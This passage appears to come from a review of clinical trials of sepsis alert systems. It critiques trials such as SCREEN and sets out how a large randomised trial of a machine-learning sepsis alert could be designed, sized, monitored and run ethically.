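The margin of error includes both a large benefit and a large harm. The primary outcome may also have hidden part of any benefit, because it measured time to treatment from when staff suspected sepsis. Suppose an alert leads a doctor to suspect sepsis in a child at 10:00 instead of 11:00, and treatment takes 70 minutes either way. The child is treated an hour earlier, but the treatment counts as late in both cases. The results for shock do not have this problem, but they are imprecise because few children with suspected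 sepsis go into shock.

The finding also shows that staff approval is poor evidence of benefit, because a hospital that relied on interviews and continued use would have judged this alert a success.

### The stepped-wedge design

The children's trial and SCREEN both used a stepped-wedge design, a type of cluster randomised trial in which every department or ward eventually gets the alert, at a randomly assigned time. Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues set out the plan for SCREEN in *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* (2021). They divided 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals into nine groups of five, and the trial into ten periods of two months. No ward had visible alerts in the first period, and five more wards got them in each later period, until all 45 had them in the last.

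Until a ward switched to visible alerts, the same software ran there with its alerts hidden. The team could therefore identify the patients in both groups who triggered alerts.

Hospitals can accept this design more easily than one that denies some wards the alert altogether, and staff trainers can move from one group of wards to the next. The disadvantage is that patients without the alert come mainly from the early months and patients with it mainly from the later ones. If patients become sicker over time, the alert looks worse than it is, as in this invented example:

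| Deaths | Without the alert | With the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier months | 256 of 8,000 (3.2%) | 54 of 2,000 (2.7%) |
| Later months | 84 of 2,000 (4.2%) | 288 of 8,000 (3.6%) |
| Total | 340 of 10,000 (3.4%) | 342 of 10,000 (3.4%) |

The death rate was about 15% lower with the alert in each half of the trial, but the totals for the whole trial show no difference. Researchers therefore have to compare patients from the same period, usually with a statistical model that estimates how risk changed over time.

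### Deaths in SCREEN

SCREEN's alert used quick SOFA, which counts three signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. If a patient had at least two within 12 hours, the electronic record alerted the nurse and doctor and guided them through an assessment. Critical Care Reviews' *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* gives the main results for 60,055 patients on 43 wards between October 2019 and July 2021.

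Within 90 days, 3.2% of patients with the alert (937 of 29,442) and 3.1% of those without it (961 of 30,613) had died in hospital. The crude difference was almost zero (margin of error 0.2 points lower to 0.3 points higher). After adjustment for ward and period, the risk of death was 15% lower with the alert (margin of error 7% to 23% lower). The team estimated that the alert prevented one in-hospital death for every 206 patients screened.

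The gap between the crude and adjusted results has the same cause as in the invented example. COVID-19 arrived partway through the trial, and patients in the alert group were more likely to have it when admitted (11.8% against 5.2%). They were also more likely to have a weakened immune system (22.7% against 15.8%). Both differences would probably raise the death rate in the alert group.

Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis Screening Decreases Mortality. Well, not really* argues that the trial should not change hospital practice. It emphasises the crude result, calls the benefit minuscule, and criticises JAMA for not discussing whether the difference matters clinically. But the crude comparison is the wrong test of a stepped-wedge trial, because it mixes the alert's effect with the pandemic's. If the adjusted estimate is right, the benefit would justify such a cheap alert.

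A better reason to doubt the adjusted estimate is that it depends heavily on the statistical model. The model is used to estimate the risk of death in each period had there been no alert, and by the ninth period only five of the planned 45 wards were still without it. The pandemic also affected wards differently. Some became intensive care units, and the team excluded their data for those months. If the wards still waiting for the alert happened to receive sicker patients than others in the same period, the adjusted estimate would overstate how many lives the alert saved.

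Sensible Medicine also objects to counting only deaths in hospital. The trial counted everyone who went home before day 90 as alive, even if they died the following week. Stays were slightly shorter with the alert (a median of 3.7 days against 3.9), so a few patients in that group could have died at home instead of in hospital. Counting deaths from any cause within 90 days, in or out of hospital, would have avoided this problem.

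### Treatment and harms in SCREEN

The alert changed what staff did for patients who triggered it. Doctors acknowledged 72% of alerted cases, compared with 13% in the control group. Some staff in the control group saw alerts because patients had moved between wards or because their ward was switching over. This overlap would make any real effect look smaller.

| Patients who triggered an alert | Visible alert (4,299) | Masked alert (5,394) |
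|---|---|---|
| Lactate test within 12 hours | 14.2% | 10.3% |
| Intravenous fluids within 12 hours | 14.4% | 6.8% |
| Blood cultures during the ward stay | 60.3% | 49.9% |
| New antibiotics during the ward stay | 80.8% | 72.2% |

These changes seem too small to account for the estimated fall in deaths. One death avoided per 206 patients means about 140 fewer deaths in the alert group. The increase in antibiotic use corresponds to about 370 extra patients treated, so if antibiotics explained the whole effect, they would have had to save more than one in three of those patients. Earlier treatment or closer nursing could have helped other patients too, but an effect of this size would still be surprising.

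The table does not show that the alert increased antibiotic use across the wards. Fewer patients triggered an alert when alerts were visible (14.6% against 17.6%), so the two columns are less comparable. Across all patients, the average number of days without antibiotics in the first 90 days was nearly the same, 83.8 with the alert and 83.9 without it.

The other outcomes were mixed:

| Outcome | With the alert | Without the alert | Adjusted change with the alert |
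|---|---|---|---|
| Admission to intensive care | 6.0% | 5.1% | Odds 3% higher (6% lower to 13% higher) |
| Drugs to support blood pressure | 2.9% | 2.8% | Risk 14% lower (6% to 22% lower) |
| Mechanical ventilation | 2.8% | 2.3% | Odds 7% lower (16% lower to 3% higher) |
| Emergency "code blue" call | 1.0% | 0.6% | Odds 24% higher (2% to 50% higher) |
| New dialysis or similar treatment | 4.5% | 3.6% | Odds 20% higher (11% to 31% higher) |
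| New *C. difficile* infection | 0.6% | 0.5% | Odds 30% higher (3% to 65% higher) |
| New drug-resistant organism | 1.8% | 2.0% | Odds 12% lower (1% to 22% lower) |

Code blue calls, which summon a team to a patient whose heart or breathing has stopped or is about to, became more common. An alert that caught deterioration early should have reduced them. Dialysis also increased while the use of drugs to support blood pressure fell, which is hard to reconcile because both treat patients with failing organs.

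Sensible Medicine attributes the increases in code blue calls, dialysis and *C. difficile* to overtreatment. The pandemic could also explain them if the statistical model did not fully adjust for it. But incomplete adjustment would also weaken the mortality result, which relies on much the same adjustment. A hospital that accepts SCREEN as evidence of fewer deaths should therefore take its signs of harm just as seriously.

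Critical Care Reviews rates the internal validity of the SCREEN trial as moderate, which seems fair. The trial is the strongest evidence that any sepsis alert reduces deaths in hospital, but it tested an alert based on a rule that a nurse could apply by hand. It does not show that a machine-learning model would do as well or better.

### Smaller trials of rule-based alerts

Before SCREEN, trials of rule-based alerts were mostly disappointing. A 2012 trial in intensive care tested an alert based on the SIRS signs and found no reduction in length of stay or time to complete treatment. A 2015 trial in two intensive care units tested an electronic tool for evaluating and treating sepsis. Clinicians made little use of it, and time to treatment did not change.

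Downing and colleagues' 2019 trial randomised 1,123 general-ward patients at a US teaching hospital to usual care with or without an alert for severe sepsis. Doctors placed new antibiotic orders within three hours for 35% of patients with the alert and 37% of those without it. Deaths did not differ significantly either. One limitation was that the same doctors could have patients in both groups, so what they learned from alerts might have influenced how they treated control patients.

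Another trial tested an alert that reminded staff to finish treatment. It enrolled 1,377 patients whom clinicians already suspected of having sepsis and who were at risk of missing the three-hour deadline for the standard treatments. The system paged staff for a randomly chosen half of these patients.

| | Paging alerts (670) | Control (707) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All recommended treatments ordered | 29.6% | 21.1% | 8.5 points (3.9 to 13.1) |
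| All recommended treatments delivered | 22.7% | 17.1% | 5.6 points (1.4 to 9.8) |
| Deaths | 8.4% | 8.3% | 0.1 points (about 3 lower to 3 higher) |

In Medicom's *Can information technology improve guideline adherence in sepsis care*, the researcher Dr Leisman points out that many patients stopped antibiotics early or had negative cultures. In both groups, more than two-thirds of patients had only negative cultures. Negative cultures do not rule out sepsis, but many of these patients may have had little to gain from prompt treatment. The trial shows that reminders can improve a process measure, but it was too small to show whether that improvement saves lives.

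### Trials of related systems

Hospitals also use alerts for any kind of deterioration. Rossetti and colleagues' 2025 trial tested one called CONCERN, which infers nurses' worry about a patient from how often and when they record observations. The trial randomised 74 hospital units and covered 60,893 stays. After adjustment, the rate of death during the stay was 36% lower on units with CONCERN (margin of error 22% to 47%), and the rate of sepsis was 7% lower (1% to 14%).

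The sepsis result does not show that a sepsis alert would work. Sepsis was a secondary outcome, the margin of error only just excludes no effect, and CONCERN does not indicate which illness to look for. Most of the fall in deaths must have had other causes, because a 7% fall in sepsis is far too small to explain it. Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by about a quarter, perhaps because staff were acting sooner.

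CONCERN also relies on the clinical behaviour that critics regard as a shortcut in sepsis models, but its purpose is to alert the rest of the team to one nurse's concern. A doctor elsewhere in the hospital may not know what that nurse already knows.

A Taiwanese trial reviewed by Taj and colleagues shows that researchers can test whether an artificial intelligence warning reduces deaths, although the trial did not concern sepsis. It randomised 15,965 hospital patients. For one group, software used an electrocardiogram to estimate each patient's risk of death and warned the doctor if the risk was high. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in this group had died, compared with 4.3% of those without the warnings. The benefit was concentrated among patients whom the software had classed as high risk. This was the only randomised trial in the review with deaths as its primary outcome.

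Artificial intelligence can also influence sepsis care without a bedside alert. Boussina, Allison and Quintero (2026), in *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence*, used large language models to check records against SEP-1, the US quality measure, and give doctors feedback in near real time. The trial involved 66 physicians and 301 patients. Clinical Trials Arena reports SEP-1 compliance of 82.9% with the feedback and 70.1% without it (p = 0.02). Compliance is a process measure that the feedback was designed to improve, so the result is weak evidence about survival.

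### What pooled analyses find

Combining trials could provide the sample size that each one lacks. A 2022 analysis, *Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care for the management*, combined six randomised trials with 30 non-randomised studies and found a 29% lower risk of death with alerts (margin of error 19% to 38%). Machine-learning alerts appeared to reduce the risk by 44%, compared with 27% for rule-based alerts.

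These figures are not a summary of the randomised evidence. The analysis was Bayesian, which means that it started from a prior estimate of the effect and then updated it with new data. The prior came from the non-randomised studies, so any bias in them carried through to the result. An invented example shows how strong this influence can be:

| | Change in risk of death | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
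| Non-randomised studies (the prior) | 30% lower | 20% to 39% lower |
| Randomised trials | 5% lower | 25% lower to 20% higher |
| Combined | 24% lower | 15% to 33% lower |

The trials in this example found almost no benefit, but the combined estimate still shows a large and apparently certain one. The prior receives three-quarters of the weight because its margin of error is narrower, but it could still be biased.

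The 44% figure for machine learning is also implausibly large, given that reviewers judged only 12% of sepsis deaths even possibly preventable. The analysis predates every trial in the table above except those in San Francisco and Cleveland.

The 2024 meta-analysis *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* found a 22% lower risk of death for electronic alerts alone (margin of error 8% to 33%). It also found that patients with alerts received each recommended treatment on time more often. However, the studies measured time from different starting points, including arrival, triage, the first vital signs, the alert itself and the recognition of sepsis, so "within three hours" did not mean the same thing in every study.

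Taj and colleagues searched for studies up to the end of May 2026 and decided not to pool the results. They found four sepsis studies of adults outside intensive care: the Cleveland and Thai trials, and the non-randomised studies of TREWS and COMPOSER. The two trials measured different outcomes and used different control groups. The two non-randomised studies both reported deaths but made different comparisons. Averaging the four results would therefore not estimate the effect of any action a hospital could take.

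They conclude that these systems reliably improve the process of care, but that evidence of benefit to patients remains limited. The claim about process may be too strong for sepsis. The children's trial, which was outside the review's scope, found no improvement in treatment, and the gain in Thailand was four minutes at the median. In the Cleveland trial, the gain came from an alert combined with a pharmacist. Taj and colleagues suggest pooling results once at least three randomised trials of comparable systems have reported the same outcome on the same scale.

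### Registered trials

Two large trials could provide more evidence on simple alerts. Columbia University's *Sepsis Electronic Prompting for Timely Intervention and Care for Emergency Department Patients* enrolled 25,668 emergency patients who met the SIRS criteria and randomly assigned each to no alert, a pop-up for the nurse, a pop-up for the doctor or other prescriber, or both pop-ups. *Sepsis Electronic Prompting for Timely Intervention and Care for Inpatients* applies the same approach to patients already in hospital. The registry lists both trials as completed but gives no results.

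The emergency trial avoids the labelling problem, because patients enter when they meet the alert criteria, whatever their later diagnosis. It excludes patients for whom staff have already started or ordered sepsis treatment, so it tests whether the alert is useful before that point. The four groups also let researchers compare alerting nurses with alerting doctors. However, the trial mainly tests whether alerts shorten the time to treatment, so even a clear success would not show whether they save lives.

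Trials of newer systems have similar limits. The registered trial NCT06779617 has time to vital signs as its primary outcome, which shows whether staff check patients sooner, but not whether they treat them sooner or whether more patients survive. The ISRCTN entry *Effectiveness of an artificial intelligence clinical decision support system for early detection* describes a randomised comparison of a machine-learning aid, based partly on a detailed blood count, with standard diagnosis at Tri-Service General Hospital in Taipei, Taiwan. Like ImmunoScore, this aid needs a blood test, so it can help only after someone has decided to take blood.

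## What a study able to show benefit would need

A trial of a machine-learning sepsis alert would need several hundred thousand flagged patients to detect a realistic fall in deaths. Such a trial is feasible, partly because hospital record software can now randomise patients automatically. The meaning of its result would depend on decisions the researchers made before the first patient entered.

### Stating the question

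"Does the sepsis model save lives?" is too vague to test, because the answer could differ between versions of the model, between hospitals and between ways of responding to an alert. A testable question would be:

*Among adults in emergency departments and on general wards whose score crosses the alert threshold for the first time, and for whom nobody has yet ordered blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, does showing the alert to the nurse and doctor reduce deaths from any cause within 30 days, compared with the same care without the alert?*

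The condition about orders limits the trial to patients for whom the alert might give staff new information. It does not bias the comparison, because staff decided whether to place those orders before the patient's alert could appear. The trial should also exclude patients receiving only comfort care.

The protocol has to specify the model version and how each hospital sets its threshold. A single number would not work for version 2 of Epic's model, because the same threshold catches very different shares of sepsis cases at different hospitals. The hospitals would be more comparable if each used, for example, the score that would have flagged 60% of its own sepsis stays last year.

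The protocol must also describe the training and supervision that come with the alert, as *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial* (Arabi, Vishwakarma and colleagues, 2021) does for SCREEN. Staff had training before their ward switched over, and managers then saw dashboards of response times, with targets of 15 minutes for nurses and 30 for doctors.

Researchers also need to specify what "the same care without the alert" includes, because many hospitals already screen for sepsis by hand. The 2026 review *Impact of manual sepsis screening in hospitalized adult patients* found that nurses typically screened patients at triage or once a shift. In 11 of its 17 studies, hospitals had introduced screening together with something else, most often a new sepsis protocol, which makes the effect of screening hard to isolate. A trial can avoid this problem by introducing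 any new protocol and training in both arms before it starts. A hospital that already has a vital-signs alert can leave it on in both arms, so that the trial measures what the model adds.

### Computing every score and showing half

The software should calculate scores for all patients in the same way. When a patient's score first crosses the threshold, the software should randomly assign the patient to a visible or hidden alert.

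*Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial whose design a sepsis study could follow closely. The trial tested alerts for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island. Whenever a clinician opened a chart, Epic's software checked whether the patient met the criteria for kidney injury. It randomised 6,030 patients who did, displayed a pop-up for about half of them, and logged a silent alert for the others each time the pop-up would have appeared.

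With this design, follow-up starts at the same moment in both arms, and patients stay in their randomly assigned arm however staff respond. This removes the main flaws in the TREWS comparison. The hidden alerts also show when staff opened control patients' charts, and so when they could have seen a warning had it been displayed.

A trial has to select patients by the first time their score crosses the alert threshold, because treatment after a visible alert can lower later scores.

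Hospitals can build all this with standard tools. *Development to implementation to evaluation* (Morrison, Overley and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial called PRECISE, which runs entirely inside Epic's software at six Emory hospitals. It tests the use of an alert to steer certain sepsis patients towards a different type of intravenous fluid. By the time the paper was written, the software had screened 361,522 emergency visits and randomised 2,012 patients, without research staff enrolling them one by one.

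### Patients, clinicians, wards or hospitals

The main argument against randomising patients is contamination, which occurs when staff treat control patients differently because of what they have learned from alerts. *A pragmatic parallel arm randomized-controlled trial of a multi-pronged electronic health record-based* decision tool gives an example from prescribing. If a doctor decides against an antipsychotic drug for one patient because of an alert, the doctor may also avoid it for later patients, including those in the control arm. The researchers therefore randomised doctors instead of patients.

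Randomising clinicians makes sense when one doctor makes most of the decisions about a patient's care, but many clinicians treat each hospital patient. In the kidney trial, the alerts reached a median of seven clinicians per patient. If a random half of clinicians could see sepsis alerts, fewer than 1 in 100 patients with seven clinicians would be treated only by clinicians who couldn't see them.

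Randomising by ward keeps colleagues in the same arm, but patients may move between wards in different arms. In the trial of the CONCERN deterioration alert, so many patients changed units that the team had to abandon its planned analysis by unit (Rossetti, 2024, *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*). Visible alerts may also change care or charting on a ward before a given patient reaches the alert threshold. This may have happened in SCREEN, where fewer patients triggered an alert when alerts were visible.

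Randomising whole hospitals reduces contamination the most. It also lets a trial detect effects on patients who never have an alert, such as longer waits while staff assess flagged patients. However, hospitals differ greatly, and a trial can recruit only a limited number.

Contamination may be less serious for sepsis alerts than for alerts about prescribing. A doctor who learns from one patient's alert that a fast pulse after surgery can mean sepsis may apply the lesson to a control patient, but still won't know when that patient has crossed the alert threshold. *Effectiveness of a Hospital-Based Computerized Decision Support System on Clinician Recommendations* describes a trial that randomised hospital patients because its designers thought doctors were unlikely to discuss the details of hundreds of reminders with one another.

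Randomising patients also creates a safety problem. *From assessment to improvement of elderly care in general practice*, a trial protocol, rejects it partly because a doctor who had seen an alert for one patient might assume that the next patient, who had no alert, did not have the problem. In a sepsis trial, this false reassurance could harm control patients and make the alert look better than it is. Hospitals would have to tell staff repeatedly that the software hides half the alerts. The risk is probably lowest where staff have never had such an alert.

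Hiding half the alerts also halves the work they create, so staff may respond better during the trial than they would once every alert is shown. Researchers could measure this by randomly assigning some hospitals to show alerts for half of flagged patients and others to show them for 90%. If staff at the 90% hospitals responded to a smaller share of the alerts they saw, the trial's main result would probably overstate the benefit of showing every alert.

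### How many patients

The number of patients needed in each arm is approximately:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ is the death rate without the alert and *p*₂ the rate with it. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided significance level of 5%, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. To detect a fall from 10% to 9%:

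*n* = 7.85 × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.09 × 0.91) ÷ 0.01² ≈ 13,500

The answer depends heavily on the denominator, the group of patients among whom researchers count deaths. The table below uses the earlier example based on Tufts, in which 205 of the 1,405 flagged stays involved sepsis. It assumes that 10% of patients with sepsis die and that the alert prevents a tenth of those deaths. The overall death rates of 0.70% and 3% in the table are also assumptions.

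| Patients counted | Number per 10,000 stays | Deaths without the alert | Deaths with the alert | Patients needed per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 330 | 10% | 9% | 13,500 |
| All patients | 10,000 | 0.70% | 0.667% | 980,000 |
| Patients whose score crosses the threshold | 1,405 | 3% | 2.855% | 212,000 |

If a study counts only patients identified as having sepsis, its two arms would not contain similar patients, because the alert affects who is identified. Counting all patients avoids this problem, but about 97% of them do not have sepsis, and their deaths make it hard to detect the small change in mortality among those who do.

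Counting patients from their first threshold crossing is the best compromise. The crossing comes before the alert, so the alert cannot affect who is in the group. If the death rate among the 205 flagged patients with sepsis falls by one percentage point, about two fewer patients die, and the death rate among all 1,405 flagged patients falls by about 0.15 points.

The advantage of this choice is larger than the table shows. The figure for all patients is based on the assumption that the alert helps everyone with sepsis, including the 125 patients the model misses. If only flagged patients benefit, a trial that counted everyone would need more than 2.5 million patients per arm.

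A trial with two arms of 212,000 flagged patients would need about 3 million hospital stays. Mass General Brigham had nearly 200,000 encounters in six months, so eight health systems of that size could supply the patients in about a year. Excluding patients who already had orders for cultures or antibiotics would make the trial longer, although the alert might do more for each remaining patient.

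The required size also depends on how much good the alert does:

| Fall in deaths among flagged patients with sepsis | Where the figure comes from | Flagged patients needed per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | Bayesian Health's advertised benefit | 63,000 |
| 10% | The example above | 212,000 |
| 3% | Share of sepsis deaths in which reviewers found late recognition and possible preventability | 2.4 million |

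A large trial could therefore test for benefits as large as developers advertise, or somewhat smaller. It could not rule out the even smaller benefit expected if alerts only prevented fatal delays in recognizing sepsis.

SCREEN's planned size of 65,250 patients was based on the very optimistic assumption that the alert would halve deaths among the patients with sepsis who triggered it. Preventing every death that the US reviewers thought even possibly preventable would reduce deaths by only 12%. If the team had assumed that reduction, the formula would have given nearly 180,000 patients per arm, before any allowance for randomising wards.

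That allowance can be large, because patients on the same ward, like those on the same shift in the Thai trial, each add less information than a patient randomised individually. In a trial that assigns each ward or hospital to one arm throughout, researchers multiply the sample by:

inflation = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of patients per cluster, and *ρ* is the intracluster correlation, which measures how similar outcomes are within a ward or hospital. With 500 patients per cluster and a correlation of 0.005, the required sample size is multiplied by 1 + 499 × 0.005, or about 3.5. Each arm would then need about 740,000 patients instead of 212,000, from almost 1,500 clusters.

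At an average death rate of 3%, even a correlation of 0.005 means that rates on different wards typically differ from the average by about 1.2 percentage points. Arabi and colleagues estimated a correlation of 0.22 from their own records, which would multiply the sample needed for the simple kind of trial just described by 111. The increase is much smaller in a stepped-wedge trial such as SCREEN, because each ward is also compared with itself over time. Any team planning to randomise wards should first estimate the correlation from its own data.

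Contamination also increases the number of patients needed, but usually by less than clustering does. If it removes a share *c* of the difference between the arms, the sample must be 1 ÷ (1 − *c*)² times as large. Wilson and colleagues enlarged the kidney trial by 20% to allow for contamination, which compensates for losing about 9% of the difference. Contamination would have to remove nearly half the difference to increase the sample as much as clustering that multiplies it by 3.5.

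On these figures, a trial that measures deaths should randomise individual patients, because randomising wards or hospitals would probably make the trial impossible. Contamination would still make the estimated benefit smaller than the true benefit, and the researchers would have to acknowledge this.

### Deaths, time at home and harms

The primary endpoint should be death from any cause, in or out of hospital, within 30 days of the first threshold crossing. Researchers can find deaths after discharge by linking hospital records to death registers. SCREEN counted only deaths in hospital, and the kidney trial assumed that patients discharged before day 14 had survived to that day without further kidney trouble. Either approach could miss harm if an alert led staff to discharge patients too soon.

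Days alive and out of hospital are a useful second measure. Over 30 days, a patient who goes home on day 5 and stays well scores 25. One who goes home on day 5 but later spends ten days back in hospital scores 15, and one who dies in hospital without going home scores 0. The measure captures readmissions, and a trial using it needs fewer patients than one that counts only deaths. But 25 patients who each go home a day earlier can count as much as one life saved, so researchers should report deaths separately.

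Time to antibiotics and the number of sepsis diagnoses belong among the secondary measures, where they can help explain a result.

Researchers should count harms among everyone they randomise, because most flagged patients do not have sepsis and unnecessary treatment can only harm them. Besides the harms that SCREEN tracked, a new trial should measure fluid overload and kidney injury. It should also monitor waiting times for patients without alerts, though a trial that randomises patients cannot properly test how alerts affect those waits.

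The software should also record how staff respond to alerts. Arabi and colleagues explain that a doctor in SCREEN could confirm sepsis, reject it, ask for a later reminder or reply "I am not from the primary team". The last option helps distinguish an alert that reached the wrong doctor from one that the right doctor rejected. Along with the response times listed earlier, these replies would help explain why a trial found no benefit.

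Physicians should also review a sample of records, with every mention of the alert removed so that they don't know which patients had visible alerts. Reviewing 2,000 flagged patients would estimate a positive predictive value of 15% to within about 1.6 percentage points. Even with the mentions removed, reviewers' findings might differ between arms, because visible alerts lead to more cultures, which give reviewers more evidence of infection. The review can show what kinds of patients the model flags and why some died, but it should not be used to decide which patients to include in the main analysis.

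Researchers should choose subgroups in advance, using only information known before the alert, such as age, score, ward type, hospital type and time since admission. SCREEN's planned subgroups included patients with a documented source of infection. That choice is riskier because an alert can prompt the tests that find the source. Even a very large trial will have little power to compare subgroups. If the effect differs between two equal-sized subgroups by as much as the overall effect, detecting that difference takes about four times as many patients as detecting the overall effect.

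### When to stop the trial

The kidney trial shows why a sepsis trial needs careful safety monitoring. Overall, the alert made no clear difference. In the alert group, 21.3% of patients had worsening kidney injury, needed dialysis or died, compared with 20.9% in the control group. But at the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients in the alert group died (59 patients), compared with 8.6% in the control group (33 patients).

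Nobody found out why. F. Perry Wilson, who led the trial, describes the search in *The challenge of minimal risk in e-alert trials* (The BMJ, 2021). The team checked that it had not swapped the two groups, looked for inappropriate fluids and missed tests, and reviewed every death at those hospitals. The causes of death were ordinary, such as heart failure, cancer and sepsis.

The excess could be due to chance. The two hospitals had only 13% of the patients, and the team chose to compare teaching with non-teaching hospitals after seeing the data. However, the difference in deaths was large (p = 0.003), and the alert had seemed harmless because it only displayed information already in the record.

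The trial's stopping rules could not have detected the problem. Its guidelines required less evidence to stop for harm (p ≤ 0.005) than for benefit (p ≤ 0.001). But the only formal interim analysis took place before the two non-teaching hospitals joined, and it did not break down results by hospital. SCREEN had no interim analysis.

A sepsis trial should have an independent board that examines deaths at each hospital several times during the trial. If deaths at one hospital trigger a warning, the board should review that hospital's deaths and workflow, and it could pause the sepsis alert there while the trial continued elsewhere. One hospital's warning should not automatically stop the whole trial, because it may be false. If 20 hospitals each had a 0.5% chance of a false warning at each check, there would be about a 10% chance of at least one at any given check.

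Wilson's next kidney trial took a similar approach. *Researchers and IRBs Reconsider Minimal Risk After Trial Results* reports that its plan added interim safety analyses at non-teaching hospitals, and that an outside board would decide whether the trial should continue. The trial enrolled more than 5,000 patients and tested alerts about drugs that can damage the kidneys. Zoler (2022) reports in *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression* that clinicians stopped more of these drugs, and that Wilson concluded the alerts had not endangered patients.

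### Reporting standards

Several checklists set out what researchers should report about medical prediction models. TRIPOD+AI covers studies that develop a model or test its accuracy. DECIDE-AI covers small early studies of live use, including how staff interact with the system. SPIRIT-AI covers trial protocols, and CONSORT-AI covers the results of randomised trials.

The CONSORT-AI checklist, which Rossetti reproduces for CONCERN, adds items to the usual checklist for trials. Researchers must state which version of the algorithm they used, how they obtained its input data and how they handled missing or poor data. They must also describe how the algorithm's output contributed to decisions and say whether others can access the system or its code. For a sepsis alert, these details would let another hospital judge whether it was using the same intervention.

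Checklists such as CONSORT-AI improve reporting, but a badly designed trial can still comply with them. Under CONSORT-AI, researchers should report an analysis of performance errors or explain why they did not do one. In the CONCERN trial, an error meant a failure to produce a score every hour. By that definition, a series of reassuring scores before a patient's death would not count as an error. A sepsis trial should report clinically important misses as well as software failures.

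### Model updates and reusing trial data

A trial gives the clearest answer if the model stays the same throughout. The CONCERN team had planned to release a new version every three months, because nurses might change how they recorded observations once software was using those records. The team found no need for updates in an interim analysis, so it kept one version for the whole trial.

Keeping a model unchanged during a study can be risky if the hospital changes a laboratory test or how it records vital signs. Before the study starts, researchers should specify in the protocol what would justify an update. They could then estimate the alert's effect separately for each version before combining the results, since a new version may flag different patients.

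A developer may also release a new model soon after the trial ends. Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models*, propose a way to avoid starting again, which they call BRIDGE:

1. Run the new model on the records of patients from the old trial.
2. Keep the data for patients whom both models flag, since the alert should have the same effect on them.
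3. Recruit new patients whom only the new model flags, plus any others needed to complete the sample.

If the two trials have the same planned size and split between arms, and both models flag the same share of patients, the saving is simple:

new patients needed = full sample × (1 − share of the new model's flagged patients whom the old model also flags)

Nercessian and colleagues measured this overlap for sepsis models in the highest 5% of hourly scores, using intensive care data from 2014 and 2015. Two versions of one model, one with fixed details such as age and sex and one without, overlapped by 64.8%. Two different types of model with the same inputs overlapped by 52.3%. In the example above, these overlaps would reduce the 212,000 new patients per arm to about 75,000 and 101,000 respectively.

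The method requires the old and new trials to have similar patients, outcomes, treatments and workflows. It also assumes that clinicians follow the model's recommendations and treat a flagged patient the same way whichever model raised the flag. These are strong assumptions for sepsis, because staff dismiss many correct alerts and may respond differently to a new display.

The two models might also flag the same patient at different times, for example one at 09:00 and the other at 14:00, after staff have begun treatment. Researchers should therefore count the models as agreeing only if they flag the patient at about the same time, which would reduce the overlap. The data would also have to come from a large trial of a machine-learning sepsis alert, which still has to be run.

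### Objections to hiding alerts

The most serious ethical objection to using a control group is that researchers would deliberately withhold alerts from the doctors of patients the software had identified as at risk. However, control patients would receive the same care as patients at a hospital without the alert, and nobody yet knows whether the alert improves that care.

Early positive results can be misleading, as research on alerts for acute kidney injury shows. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* reported that seven of ten non-randomised studies found better patient outcomes, whereas three randomised trials suggested less benefit and possible harm in some groups. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients and found no reduction in deaths. Kidney injury progressed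 less often with alerts, but more patients had dialysis.

Hiding an extremely high score is harder to defend. Researchers could show every alert above a second, higher threshold and randomise only patients whose scores fall between the two. This would reassure staff, but it would exclude the patients most likely to have sepsis from the comparison, so the trial would need to be larger. Dutta and colleagues found that the positive predictive value of Epic's version 2 never exceeded 50%, even at the highest scores, which weakens the case for always showing those alerts.

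Consent is also difficult, because asking flagged patients to join would take time that some do not have and would alert patients and staff in both arms to the risk. Wilson says an ethics board can waive consent if the study poses no more than minimal risk, does not infringe patients' rights or welfare, and would be impractical with consent. The kidney trial and PRECISE both had a waiver.

The third condition is difficult for a trial that measures deaths, because an alert powerful enough to save lives might also cause some deaths. One argument is that randomisation need not add risk, because patients already receive care with or without alerts depending on which hospital they go to. Given the kidney result, an ethics board should not accept this argument unless the trial is closely monitored. Public notices and a way to opt out would also give patients some say. Refusing to allow the trial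 would not remove the risk, because hospitals can use such alerts in ordinary care without any real oversight, as Wilson points out.

Some hospitals already depend on an alert and would refuse to turn it off. They could randomise patients between the existing alert and a new one, but that would show only which was better. If neither alert helped patients, the trial would find no difference, the same result as if both helped equally. The study therefore needs at least some hospitals that have no alert or are willing to hide theirs for some patients.

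### From silent running to a multi-hospital trial

No hospital should begin with a trial of several hundred thousand patients. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* (2026), a review about heart-rhythm drugs, sets out a path from tests on old data through silent running and early live use to a randomised trial and later surveillance. A version for sepsis alerts might look like this:

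| Stage | What the hospitals do | Reasons to stop or go back |
|---|---|---|
| Past records | Set the threshold and count the sepsis cases flagged before clinicians acted | The model flags few patients whom staff had not already suspected |
| Silent running | Score live patients and assign them to two dummy arms, with all alerts hidden | Scores are wrong or late, or the dummy arms differ more than chance would explain |
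| Live pilot at a few hospitals | Show alerts for a random half of flagged patients | Staff cannot keep up, contamination is severe or harm appears |
| Multi-hospital trial | Continue randomising and compare deaths within 30 days | The independent board finds clear benefit or harm |
| Routine use, if the alert helped | Hide a small random share of alerts | Accuracy or staff response deteriorates |

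Silent running can reveal faults that tests on old records miss. When the PRECISE team checked 25 patients by hand, four had missing vital signs, which the software had counted as zeros. A sepsis model with this fault might treat a missing blood pressure as a fatally low one. The team changed the rules to exclude such patients, and a second check of 25 found no errors.

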